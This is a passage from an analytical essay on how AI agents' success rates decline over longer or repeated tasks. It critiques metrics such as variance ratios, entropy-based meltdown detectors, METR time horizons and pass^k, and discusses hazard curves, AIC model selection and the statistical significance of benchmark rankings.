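| DeepSeek V3 | 0.93 / 0.96 | 0.94 / 0.95 | 0.84 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.87 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 0.91 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.93 | 0.77 / 0.80 | 0.69 / 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.73 / 0.84 | 0.41 / 0.58 | 0.39 / 0.55 | 0.50 / 0.62 |

A successful attempt scores 1 on both measures, so the difference between them comes entirely from partial credit for failures. Dividing that difference by the failure rate gives the average credit per failure. For DeepSeek V3, this was about 0.56 on long tasks and 0.28 on very long ones. Its pass@1 hardly changed between the two, so that score alone would not show that its failed attempts fell much further short on the very long tasks.

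Khanal and colleagues say that the gap between GDS and pass@1 widens on longer tasks. Averaged over the ten models, it grows from 0.05 on short tasks to 0.10 on long ones, then shrinks to 0.06 on very long ones. The gap is wider on long tasks than on short ones because more attempts failed. Average credit per failure was about 0.2 on both, so failures didn't become more graceful.

Many failures weren't graceful. On very long tasks, 31% of GLM-4.5 Air's attempts failed, and 25% ended before it had completed the first subtask. About four in five of its failures therefore earned little or nothing. This doesn't prove that the agents broke down early, because scores are based on the files left at the end. An agent that did most of the research but never saved a report could also score zero.

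Because GDS is a single score at the end of an attempt, it can't show when progress stopped or whether the agent damaged work it had already done. Nor is task length the same as depth. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while a programming task of the same length needs 15 to 25. From short to very long tasks, the average GDS fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in programming but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. (This also complicates the study's claim that success falls faster than geometrically with length.)

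Khanal and colleagues report two sets of pass rates, and one of their main findings holds in only one set. They say that GLM-4.5 Air falls from first place on short tasks to fourth on very long ones. This is true in the set where it passes 94.9% of short tasks. Every rate in that set is a multiple of 1/99, and there are 99 tasks of each length, so the set seems to use one result per task instead of all three attempts. In the other set, shown in the table above, GLM-4.5 Air ranks fourth at every length.

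### A variance ratio that follows from the pass rates

Khanal and colleagues also define a Variance Amplification Factor (VAF), which is the variance of pass@1 across long and very long tasks divided by the variance across short and medium tasks. A value above 1 means that a model's results vary more on the longer tasks.

For results that are either 1 or 0, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. It is highest at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. The ratio should therefore follow almost entirely from the two pass rates. DeepSeek V3 passed 93.3% of the shorter tasks and 83.2% of the longer ones:

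(0.832 × 0.168) / (0.933 × 0.067) ≈ 2.2

The study reports 2.49. The same calculation comes close for the other nine models:

| | Shorter tasks | Longer tasks | VAF from pass rates | Reported VAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 83.2% | 2.44 | 2.60 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 93.3% | 83.2% | 2.24 | 2.49 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.4% | 81.8% | 2.82 | 2.48 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 90.7% | 72.7% | 2.35 | 2.37 |
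| Qwen3 32B | 72.7% | 48.8% | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Mistral 24B | 63.0% | 59.9% | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.1% | 44.6% | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 30B | 62.8% | 26.6% | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Mistral Nemo | 31.8% | 13.8% | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 4.9% | 0.31 | 0.26 |

The remaining differences may come from averaging three attempts per task, which reduces the variance by an amount that depends on how often those attempts agree.

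Khanal and colleagues find that the four best models have the highest VAF, which they call a "capability signature", and they recommend choosing models that have both a high pass rate on long tasks and a high VAF. The pattern follows from the arithmetic of pass/fail scores, whose variance is greatest at a pass rate of 50%. A model that falls from 93% towards 80% moves closer to 50%, so its variance rises, while the variance of a model that falls from 30% towards 10% shrinks.

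Choosing a model for its high VAF can favor the worse model. Suppose two models both pass 95% of short tasks. One also passes 95% of long tasks and has a VAF of 1, while the other passes only 60% and has a VAF of about 5. The recommendation also includes a high pass rate, but once a buyer knows the pass rates on short and long tasks, the VAF adds almost no information.

The split between strong and weak models is also less clear than Khanal and colleagues suggest. They say that the confidence intervals of the top four models don't overlap with those of the other six, but DeepSeek V3's interval (1.44 to 4.44) overlaps with Qwen3 32B's (1.07 to 1.54), as do those of MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5.

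A more basic problem is that the VAF measures differences between tasks, while Khanal and colleagues interpret it as variation from run to run. A model that always solves the same 83 of 100 tasks is completely predictable on each task, yet its results still vary across tasks. Measuring unpredictability requires comparing repeated attempts at the same task. For example, Khanal and colleagues cite an earlier result in which GPT-4o had a pass@1 of 61% and a pass^8 of 25% on retail tasks. If every task had the same 61% chance on every attempt, pass^8 would be only about 2%, so GPT-4o must have solved some tasks quite reliably and others rarely. Khanal and colleagues have three attempts per task, so they could make the same comparison at each length.

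### A meltdown detector that misses loops

The study's last measure, the Meltdown Onset Point, is used to detect a sudden breakdown during an attempt. It is the first step at which the agent's choice of tools becomes disorderly. Khanal and colleagues define a meltdown as a change from coherent progress to incoherent behaviour, such as repeating the same tool calls, contradicting earlier observations or inventing tool results.

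They measure disorder by entropy over a window of five tool calls. If p_i is the share of those calls that use tool i, then:

H = −(sum over i of p_i × log₂ p_i)

The detector reports a meltdown when H is above 1.711 bits and higher than it was five steps earlier. Khanal and colleagues set the definition's minimum increase to zero, so any increase is enough.

With only five calls in the window, few values are possible:

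| Last five tool calls | Entropy (bits) | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| One tool, five times | 0 | No |
| Two tools, used three times and twice | 0.97 | No |
| Three tools, used twice, twice and once | 1.52 | No |
| Four tools, one of them used twice | 1.92 | Yes |
| Five different tools | 2.32 | Yes |

The threshold therefore means that the agent has used at least four different tools in its last five calls. An agent can do that while working well, for example by listing the files in a folder, reading one, changing it, running the tests and reading the file again.

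An agent stuck on one call has an entropy of zero, and one that alternates between two calls stays below 1 bit. The detector can't flag either loop, although looping is the first example in the study's definition of a meltdown.

Two of the strongest models had the highest reported rates. The detector flagged 19% of DeepSeek V3's attempts at very long tasks, typically around step 17, and 13% of MiniMax M2.5's, typically around step 24. It flagged 4% of Kimi K2.5's and none of GLM-4.5 Air's. The other six models had rates of 2% or less at every length.

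Khanal and colleagues call this a paradox and explain it by saying that strong models try elaborate strategies that sometimes spiral out of control, while weak models follow shallow routines. One of their examples of spiralling is calling the same tool repeatedly with slightly different arguments. But the detector ignores arguments, so this behaviour would lower the entropy, not raise it.

A simpler explanation is that DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5 use a wider mix of tools, or keep working for longer and so have more chances to cross the threshold. Khanal and colleagues don't report how the success rates of flagged and unflagged attempts compare, which would help show whether the detector finds failures at all. They plan to check the detector against hand-labelled attempts, but they leave the labelling to future work and their accuracy table is blank. They set the thresholds automatically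 from 1,590 attempts at short tasks.

They nevertheless suggest that when the detector goes off, an agent should save its progress and restart with a fresh context. They haven't tested this. It might help a confused agent, but it could also interrupt one that is working normally.

Their software already checks for loops more directly. To save money, it stops an attempt when the agent makes the same call with the same arguments three times within six steps. Reporting how often this happened, and at which step, would have given a simple measure of the looping that the entropy score misses.

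## How can data show whether a decline is steady or a cliff?

The simplest kind of steady decline has a constant hazard. If a model gets each step right with probability r, independently of the other steps, and one wrong step ruins the result, its chance of success after H steps is:

success = r^H

With r = 0.95, the chance of success is 60% after 10 steps and 36% after 20. Doubling the number of steps squares it. On a logarithmic vertical scale the curve is a straight line, so a quick plot will often show whether this rule is plausible.

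Model A declines steadily in a slightly different sense, since it loses the same number of tasks in every round. If it had a constant hazard and still ended at 50 tasks, it would have 71 left after round 5 instead of 75. With only 100 tasks, chance could easily account for a gap of four, so these data couldn't show which kind of steady decline A follows. Either kind is easier to distinguish from a cliff, but researchers' ability to do so still depends on which depths they test and how many runs they have.

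### Rising hazards, thresholds and change points

The Weibull curve adds one parameter, k, which lets the hazard rise or fall with depth:

S(d) = exp(−(d/s)^k)

Here s sets how long runs last overall. The hazard is constant if k = 1, falls with depth if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. A change-point model instead has one hazard up to some depth and another after it. The curves below all reach 50% at depth 10:

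| Share surviving at depth | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling hazard (k = 0.5) | 80% | 61% | 50% | 38% | 25% |
| Constant hazard (k = 1) | 93% | 71% | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| Rising hazard (k = 3) | 100% | 92% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Hazard of 1% to depth 8, then about 26% | 99% | 95% | 50% | 2% | 0% |

The last two rows are hard to tell apart, although one describes a risk that grows smoothly and the other a sudden change after depth 8.

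A threshold model describes the success rate directly, as one level up to a critical depth and a lower one after it. This suits model B, which drops from 100 tasks to 50 in two rounds and stays there. A Weibull curve is a poor fit for B because it always falls to zero eventually.

Researchers often choose between such curves with the Akaike information criterion (AIC):

AIC = 2p − 2 ln L

L is the probability of the observed results under the fitted curve, and p is the number of parameters. The researcher picks the curve with the lowest AIC. Each extra parameter must raise ln L by more than 1 to lower the AIC, so with few runs the simplest curve tends to be picked even if it is slightly wrong. AIC compares only the curves the researcher tried, so one of them will be picked even if they all fit badly.

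### Nine models on synthetic tasks

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, by Shubhra Mittal, applies AIC to 10,664 runs. Nine models attempted four kinds of synthetic task, 36 combinations in all. Three of the tasks were updating account balances, following a variable through a series of assignments, and applying edits to a short string. The fourth was following a hidden chain of nodes by calling a tool at each one. A simulator checked the answers exactly, so the results are not affected by a judge's errors.

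Mittal compared geometric, threshold and linear curves. As section 1 mentioned, the geometric curve (the constant-hazard rule) won in 28 combinations, and the other eight looked like a threshold or cliff. These are the success rates of four models on the chain task:

| Steps | Qwen2.5-72B | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 7% | 53% |
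| 8 | 87% | 67% | 13% | 0% |
| 16 | 13% | 27% | 33% | 0% |

Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite started at 20% success on this task and Llama-3.2-1B failed at every length, so Mittal's claim that every model fell from near-perfect success to near zero is incorrect. Qwen2.5-7B's success rate rose after four steps, which doesn't fit any of the three curves unless the rise was due to chance.

Qwen2.5-72B looks most like a cliff. All the published rates on this task are multiples of 1/15, so there were probably 15 runs at each length. On that assumption, I fitted four curves to its results:

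| Curve | Parameters | AIC | Predicted success at 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 1 | 44 | 91%, 83%, 69%, 48% |
| One sharp drop between 8 and 16 | 3 | 34 | 96%, 96%, 96%, 13% |
| Rising hazard (Weibull) | 2 | 28 | 100%, 99%, 88%, 13% |
| Smooth S-shaped threshold | 2 | 28 | 99%, 98%, 89%, 12% |

The constant hazard clearly fits worst, but the rising hazard and the smooth threshold fit equally well. Mittal's set of curves had no flexible curve for a rising hazard, such as the Weibull. A straight-line decline also has a rising hazard, but it can't stay nearly flat and then fall steeply. A model whose risk grew gradually could therefore have counted as a cliff.

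A test at 12 steps would show more about how quickly success fell than more runs at the same four lengths, none of which is between 8 and 16 steps. Both smooth curves predict about 50% success at 12 steps, while a single sharp drop predicts either 96% or 13%. To find a cliff, an evaluator could start with widely spaced lengths and then test every length in the gap where success falls.

If the evaluator searches every possible depth for a change point, chance alone will often produce a depth where the hazard seems to change. To estimate how large a change to expect by chance, the evaluator can simulate many sets of runs with a constant hazard and search each set in the same way.

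### When falling accuracy looks like a rising hazard

Mittal also claims that the hazard rises within a run, citing a fall in average accuracy per step from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. But that average includes runs that had already gone wrong, and Mittal says agents rarely recovered from an error.

Accuracy would fall over a run even if the hazard, the chance that a run still on track goes wrong at the next step, never changed. Suppose each run lasts 30 steps, has a 5% chance of going wrong at each step, and never recovers. Average accuracy is then 76% over the first ten steps and 27% over the last ten.

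If errors were permanent, the published figures would suggest a falling hazard. Average accuracy was already 42 points below perfect in the first third, but it fell only 14 more points by the last third. This could simply mean that the weakest models failed almost immediately.

Mittal reports that the first error usually came about a third of the way through a run. This doesn't imply that the risk of a first error rises during a run, since a constant risk at each step would also produce most first errors early. The direct test is to measure, at each step, what share of the runs with no errors so far go wrong at the next one. Mittal has released the raw data, so anyone could do this.

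Mittal also tested whether the number of steps or the amount of text causes the decline. With the same number of operations but a shorter conversation history, success fell faster as tasks got longer. Mittal concludes that the number of steps is responsible but acknowledges that shortening the history also removed the model's own earlier reasoning. The experiment is good evidence against cutting the history in this way, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of text.

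### An average that predicts the wrong curve

The study gives a mean per-step reliability of 0.61 and projects success rates of 0.42 at 8 steps, 0.36 at 15, 0.33 at 20, 0.30 at 30 and 0.24 at 100. These projections can't come from raising 0.61 to the power of the number of steps, because 0.61^8 is only 0.02. No other constant per-step reliability fits them all either, since it would have to be about 0.90 to give 0.42 at 8 steps and about 0.99 to give 0.24 at 100.

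Mittal probably calculated a curve for each combination of model and task and then averaged the curves. If 24% of the combinations have an r of 1, 27% have 0.95, and the other 49% have 0.23, the mean r is 0.61. The average success rates are then 0.42, 0.37, 0.34, 0.30 and 0.24, all within about 0.01 of the published ones. The paper doesn't list r for each combination, so this shows only that averaging could produce the projections.

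If so, the projections don't describe any particular agent. The 24% success rate at 100 steps would come almost entirely from combinations that hardly ever fail. An agent with an r of 0.95 would succeed on 0.6% of tasks that long, and someone who relied on the average would expect 40 times as many successes.

### What mixing does to a curve

When tasks differ in difficulty, the hazard of the whole group can fall without any task becoming safer, as with model C. Suppose half the tasks have a hazard of 2% at every step and the other half have 30%. The pooled hazard is then 16% at the first step, 6% at the sixth and 3% at the eleventh.

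Combining results from different tasks can also hide cliffs. With only one run per task, we can't tell whether each of Model A's 50 lost tasks would fail at its own fixed round every time, or whether all 100 tasks have the same small risk of failing in every round.

An average over all tasks could look the same for a steady decline and a cliff, but repeated runs of each task show the difference. If a run that is still correct has a constant 10% chance of failing in each round, about a quarter of a task's runs fail by round 3 and another quarter are still correct after round 13. If the task has a cliff at round 7, all its runs fail then.

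Mixing different constant hazards can make the pooled hazard fall with depth, but never rise, so a rising pooled hazard is stronger evidence than a falling one that the underlying hazards change with depth. For example, Qwen2.5-72B's hazard rose from about 2% per step in the first half of its 16-step tasks to 21% in the second half, assuming the first eight steps were as easy as its 8-step tasks.

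### Is the decline faster than geometric?

Khanal and colleagues say that success on their agent tasks falls faster with task length than it would under a constant hazard, meaning a fixed chance of failure per unit of length. They treat medium and long tasks as two and four times the length of short ones. Qwen3 30B passed 75.8% of short tasks, so under a constant hazard it would have passed 0.758^4, or 33%, of long ones, but it passed 22.2%. Mistral Nemo passed 53.5% of short tasks, so it would have passed 29% of medium ones, but it passed 12.1%.

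The claim holds for those two comparisons but not for the average. Mean success on short tasks was 76.3%, from which the formula predicts 34% on long tasks, but the actual mean was 50.5%. Some of that difference comes from averaging before applying the formula, but predicting each model's result separately and then averaging still gives only 46%.

By the study's own method, eight of the ten models did better on long tasks than a constant hazard predicts. Mistral Nemo, for example, scored 12.1% against a predicted 8%. The exceptions are Qwen3 30B and GLM-4.5 Air, which fell short of its prediction by only about two points.

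The prediction also depends on the assumed task lengths. Short tasks take a person up to 5 minutes and long ones take 30 to 120, so a long task takes at least six times as long. With that ratio, the prediction based on the mean would fall to 20% or less. Measuring length in tool calls would give different ratios. Each length also uses different tasks, so none of these comparisons isolates the effect of length.

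Khanal and colleagues attribute the supposed extra decline to positively correlated errors, saying that an agent that makes a mistake tends to persist in it. But if a single error is enough to fail a task, this correlation should reduce the decline. For example, if each of two steps goes wrong 10% of the time, 81% of runs have no errors when the errors are independent, compared with 90% when they always occur together. Persistence makes failure more likely only when an agent could otherwise have corrected its first mistake.

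### Do AI agents have a half-life?

The largest debate about the shape of decline concerns the time horizons published by METR, a research non-profit. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) defines an AI's 50% time horizon as how long humans take to complete tasks that the AI solves half the time. GPT-4's horizon is about four minutes.

METR has software engineers attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. For 29% of the tasks in its newer set, it had too few valid times and used an expert's value. It then runs each AI on the tasks and fits the curve:

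log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, and α and β are fitted separately for each AI. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which p is 50%. Human time differs from depth as used so far, because METR never follows one task through successive lengths.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent faces a constant hazard: if it hasn't yet failed, it has the same chance of failing in each minute of work, measured by how long the task would take a human. The 50% horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, is then a half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task. Ord attributes this to long tasks consisting of many subtasks, all of which the agent must get right.

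This theory predicts that the 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, the horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered that close enough, given the noise in the data.

Claude Opus 4.5 fits much less well. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives its 50% horizon as 289 minutes and its 80% horizon as 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. A constant half-life of 289 minutes would give an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes.

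By then the estimates had become very uncertain. In a note on the limits of time horizons, a researcher at METR (2026) said they had no idea whether the model's true 50% horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The old set had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more. METR (2026) later increased that number to 31.

In February 2026, Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after another researcher fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. The shape parameter k was below 1 for every model and around 0.6 for most, which suggests a falling hazard. For people attempting the same tasks, k was about 0.37, so their success fell more slowly on very long tasks than the models' did.

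The choice of curve matters most when estimating high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, the 99% horizon is about 52 seconds if k = 1 and 3 seconds if k = 0.6. Ord notes that METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull curve but gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. He concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain, which seems right because most of the evidence comes from success rates far below 99%.

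### Why the horizon curve can't settle it

Ord had already given the main reason for caution in a footnote to his first paper. If some tasks are harder per minute than others, the pooled hazard can fall even when each task's hazard is constant. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) works out how far this objection applies.

According to Zhao, if METR's curve fits exactly and the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, either a mixture of constant hazards or a mixture of rising hazards can produce the whole curve. Claude Opus 4.5's ratio of 0.09 is therefore compatible with a constant hazard on every task, and a Weibull fit with k below 1 doesn't show that the risk of failure falls as an agent works.

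The ratio also depends on the method. Zhao selected and weighted tasks by somewhat different rules, and the resulting slopes for Claude Opus 4.5 give a ratio of 0.25 on the old tasks and 0.18 on the new ones. Both are still below 0.32, but 0.25 is no lower than the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks of equal length seem to differ a lot in difficulty. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimated an 80% horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet of 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length, but 0.8 minutes on tasks chosen at random. The size of that gap is disputed. In the comments, a statistician who works with METR said that his own 80% horizons for recent models were about twice METR's, and suggested that Moss's result partly reflected errors in the estimates of how long the tasks take humans.

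If an agent passes half of all attempts at tasks of a certain length, repeated runs can help show whether every task has a 50% chance of success or half the tasks always succeed and half never do. Two attempts at the same task would both succeed 25% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second. Zhao recounts Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of METR's data, in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

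Zhao uses this agreement to test whether the hazard is constant. Requiring two successes instead of one doubles the total risk. If the hazard is constant, doubling the task's length also doubles the risk, so the 50% horizon for two successes out of two should be half the ordinary one. If the hazard rises, the horizon should shrink by less. Requiring four successes out of four would shorten the horizon by a factor of four under a constant hazard. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría that found an average factor of only about 2.3, which suggests a rising hazard.

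For the five strongest models in the older data, Zhao's estimates of k range from about 2 to 4, and the confidence intervals exclude a constant or falling hazard. For these estimates, Zhao compared only runs from different batches, because runs started together might fail for the same technical reason. In the newer data, this comparison was possible for five of the ten strongest models and gave the same result for three of them. When Zhao used all pairs of runs but kept only tasks with measured human times, none of the ten models showed this result.

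The test also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task continued for another hour. If long tasks are harder from the first minute, k could exceed 1 even if risk doesn't rise during a run. Zhao acknowledges this and recommends testing the same task at several lengths. The paper is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics and drafting, though Zhao reports checking the proofs and results. I find its negative result, that the horizon curve can't show a falling hazard within tasks, much more convincing than its evidence for a rising one.

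The code loop and the document test are better suited to this question because they follow the same task from one depth to the next. Repeated runs of each task could separate differences between tasks from changes in risk as depth increases.

### Cliffs produced by the measurement

The units on the horizontal axis can also make a steady decline look like a cliff. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks hardly get harder for AIs between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but do get harder below and above that range. An AI's success rate could therefore stay level from 2 to 30 minutes and then drop, even if it declined smoothly with difficulty. They argue that, for the same reason, improving from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than improving from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

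Scoring can also make a small decline look like a cliff. Suppose an answer has 50 tokens and counts as correct only if all of them are right. If each token is independently right 99% of the time, the whole answer is correct 61% of the time. If accuracy per token slips to 95%, the success rate for whole answers falls to 8%. With 500 tokens, a slip from 99.9% to 99% would reduce that rate from 61% to less than 1%.

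In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many apparent jumps in ability as language models grew larger came from all-or-nothing scores, and that the underlying improvement was smoother. The same effect can make a slow loss of accuracy under repeated transformation look like a collapse.

Comparing the pass rate with a graded score on the same runs helps show whether a decline is steady or a cliff. In Khanal and colleagues' study, Mistral Nemo's pass rate fell from 0.49 on short tasks to 0.15 on medium ones, while its graded score fell from 0.57 to 0.21. The two fell by almost the same amount, so strict scoring doesn't explain the drop.

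A cliff produced by strict scoring may still matter to the user. A program with one wrong token may not run at all, even if the other 49 tokens are right. The graded score also helps the developer, because it shows that the model was getting worse before the program stopped working.

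## When is a simple accuracy drop enough?

Telling a steady decline from a cliff takes results at many depths, and often several runs of each task. Evaluators who can't afford that, or whose decision depends on one number, can use simpler measures:

| Measure | Question it answers | Runs needed per task | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate at depth D | How much correct work is left? | One, checked at D | Hides when tasks failed |
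| Absolute drop | How many points of accuracy has the model lost? | One, checked at 0 and D | Favours models with little to lose |
| Relative drop | What share of its initial accuracy has it lost? | One, checked at 0 and D | Each model starts from different tasks |
| pass^k | Can the model repeat a success on the same input? | At least k | Doesn't measure depth |
| Area or restricted mean survival | How much of the work is correct on average, or for how long? | One, checked at every depth | Steady decline and collapse can tie |
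| ASL | A mix of first-loop accuracy, endurance and drift | One, checked at every loop, plus a similarity rating | Hard to interpret |

Pass rates and accuracy drops are the easiest scores to understand. A result like "63 of 100 tasks were still right after ten edits" needs no explanation, but an ASL of 7.25 does, because it doesn't mean 7.25 loops or 72.5% of the tasks.

Measuring only the accuracy drop at depth 10 saves less work than it seems to, because the model still has to complete the first nine rounds and the evaluator skips only the checks in between. In a code loop, those checks are test suite runs, which take very little compute, so the evaluator can measure the whole accuracy curve with almost no extra work. Measuring only the drop does save meaningful work if people have to check the output, or if the test stops at depth 1.

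Fang and colleagues estimate that their looped test takes about 6.4 times as much compute as a single pass, based on an average of 6.38 loops across 13 models. But each loop needs one call to write the code and another to describe it, so each task actually takes about 13 calls instead of one.

### Repeating a task and continuing it

*τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k, the chance that a model succeeds in all k attempts at the same task. If a model succeeds in 90% of attempts and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding in all eight is 0.9^8, or 43%. A run with a hazard of 10% per step also has a 43% chance of surviving eight steps, but pass^k measures consistency across separate attempts rather than survival through successive steps. A model could vary a lot between attempts and still preserve its successful programs through ten rewrites, or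 it could give the same answer every time and always fail at the second rewrite.

The 43% also holds only if every task is equally hard. If difficulty varies, pass^k is higher than this formula gives, as it was for GPT-4o in section 5. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that pass^k can't be lower.

Evaluators therefore shouldn't calculate pass^k from the average pass rate. The estimate in *τ-bench* works task by task. If a model succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, it is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes:

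pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With six successes in eight attempts, the estimate of pass^3 for that task is 20/56, or 36%.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that this estimate is valid only if earlier attempts don't change the outside world for later ones. A chain of transformations breaks that condition by design, because each step starts from the previous step's output.

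A small gap between occasional and consistent success can mean that a model consistently fails. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analytical tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash got all three attempts right on 15 of 48 tasks (31%) and at least one right on 26 (54%). The gap comes from the 11 tasks where its results were mixed, and it failed every attempt on the other 22. On 18 tasks of another type, it never succeeded, so the gap was zero, which is the best possible value on a measure where lower is better.

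### The denominator problem

Suppose model X solves 90 of 100 tasks before transformation and 63 after it. Model Y solves 50, mostly easier ones, and keeps 45. Y has the smaller absolute drop (5 points against 27) and keeps a larger share of its original score (90% against 70%), but X solves 18 more tasks after transformation.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends reporting the cost per success, which is the total cost, including failed attempts and human review, divided by the number of successes. If X and Y cost the same to run, each correct result from Y costs 40% more than one from X.

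The totals also don't show which model is more robust on the same tasks. If Y's 50 tasks are all among X's 90, X could have kept from 23 to 50 of them. Suppose X kept 48 of those and 15 of the other 40. It then kept 96% of the shared tasks to Y's 90%, and its low overall rate comes from tasks that Y never solved. As with the conversations in section 3, it is fairer to compare the models only on tasks that both solve at the start. Evaluators should publish the absolute counts with that comparison.

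Even this comparison needs a control, because some of the initial successes were lucky. A model with an 80% chance of solving each of 100 tasks will solve about 80. If it tries all 100 again with the same inputs, it will fail about 16 of those 80 and solve about 16 of the 20 it failed before, so its total will stay about the same. Repeating the untransformed tasks shows how much of the loss is ordinary variation.

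Dividing pass^k by pass@1 has the same weakness as the relative drop. *SEATauBench* (2026), which tests agents in Southeast Asian languages, uses this ratio with k = 3 to measure robustness. An agent that always solves ten of 100 tasks and never solves the rest gets a perfect 1, while one that always solves 80 and solves the other 20 half the time gets 0.92.

*A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2024) describes two more problems with relative drops. First, a fall from 0.8 to 0.1 is a drop of 87.5%, but a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 is a drop of −700%, so a few improvements can dominate an average over individual questions. Second, if the model got the original question wrong but some reworded versions right, the drop is undefined because the formula divides by zero. Averages usually exclude those questions.

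They suggest using Cohen's h instead, a standard measure of the difference between two proportions:

h = 2 arcsin(√after) − 2 arcsin(√before)

It is always defined, and a change and its reverse give values of the same size with opposite signs (1.57 and −1.57 in the example above). But it doesn't make the two sets of tasks comparable. It gives −0.66 and −0.10 for the totals of X and Y, so X still looks much worse.

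An accuracy drop is also a net figure, so gains can hide losses. When Ackerman and colleagues reworded factual questions, the accuracy of Mixtral, an open model, fell only from 39% to 36%. Mixtral's average h was −0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1, but 0.16 when they ignored the direction of each change. The net drop can even be negative. Codestral 22B, a coding model, improved from 60.7% to 70.6% when Fang and colleagues rearranged the layout of the task descriptions.

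### How large a difference has to be

Small differences between models may come from the choice of tasks. The ASL scores are based on MBPP Plus, a task set maintained by the EvalPlus project. In April 2024, EvalPlus removed broken tasks, cutting the set from 399 to 378, and expected this to raise pass rates by about four points. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) excluded another 28 because of problems with the reference used to judge correctness.

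The standard error is the typical amount by which a score would differ with another, equally good sample of tasks. Each task adds between 0 and 10 to the average that makes up ASL, so if the average is m, the variance can't be more than m(10 − m). For an ASL near 7.25:

standard error ≤ √(7.25 × 2.75 / 378) ≈ 0.23

The true value is probably close to this limit, because most tasks either fail in the first loop and add nothing, or survive all ten and add nearly the maximum.

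The models ranked 6th to 13th, from o3-mini to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, have scores from 7.456 to 7.253. Eight tasks lasting all ten loops instead of failing at the first would be enough to make up this 0.20 difference. If two models' scores came from separate samples of tasks, they would need to differ by about 0.64 for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. By that standard, even o3-mini's lead over GPT-4 Turbo, which ranks 20 places lower, would be borderline.

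Relative to its scale, ASL is about as precise as a pass rate, which has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points when it is 75% on 378 tasks. A small accuracy drop can be measured more precisely, because the same tasks are tested before and after the transformations. If 5% of tasks go from passing to failing and none go from failing to passing, the standard error of the drop is only 1.1 points.

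Comparing two models task by task gives a more precise result for the same reason. Both models usually find the same tasks hard, so an unusually hard sample lowers both scores and affects the difference less. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates the effect for HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems. To be told apart, two models near 50% need to differ by about 11 points if the analysis ignores the pairing and about 8 if it accounts for it. If the evaluator also averages several answers to each problem, 2 to 4 points are enough.

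Averaging repeated runs removes the randomness in a model's answers, which Wang calls prediction noise, but not data noise, which comes from the particular choice of questions. Wang found that prediction noise was usually larger than data noise in paired comparisons, so repeated runs are often worthwhile.

Wang finds that, as a rule of thumb, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of one model's score. If this holds for ASL, two models need to be about 0.45 apart for the difference to be significant, so the order of ranks 6 to 13 still isn't established. For the 0.20 gap between ranks 6 and 13 to be significant, those two models would have to get different results on no more than about 15 of the 378 tasks.

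Fang and colleagues' own checks also show that these ranks mean little. Across different prompts and temperatures, o4-mini scored between 7.299 and 7.622. GPT-4.1 led it by 0.04 in the main test but trailed it by 0.41 at a temperature of 0.2. The tasks were the same each time, so these shifts come only from the settings and the models' randomness.

The bootstrap is a simple way to get an interval for the difference between two models on any of these scores. The evaluator draws 378 tasks at random from the 378, allowing repeats, and calculates the difference on that sample. After this has been repeated several thousand times, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. If it includes zero, the data don't show which model is better.

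Each draw must keep both models' results for a task together, or the comparison loses the benefit of pairing. For a curve, it must also keep a run's results at all depths together, because a program that is wrong at round 4 is likely to be wrong at round 5.

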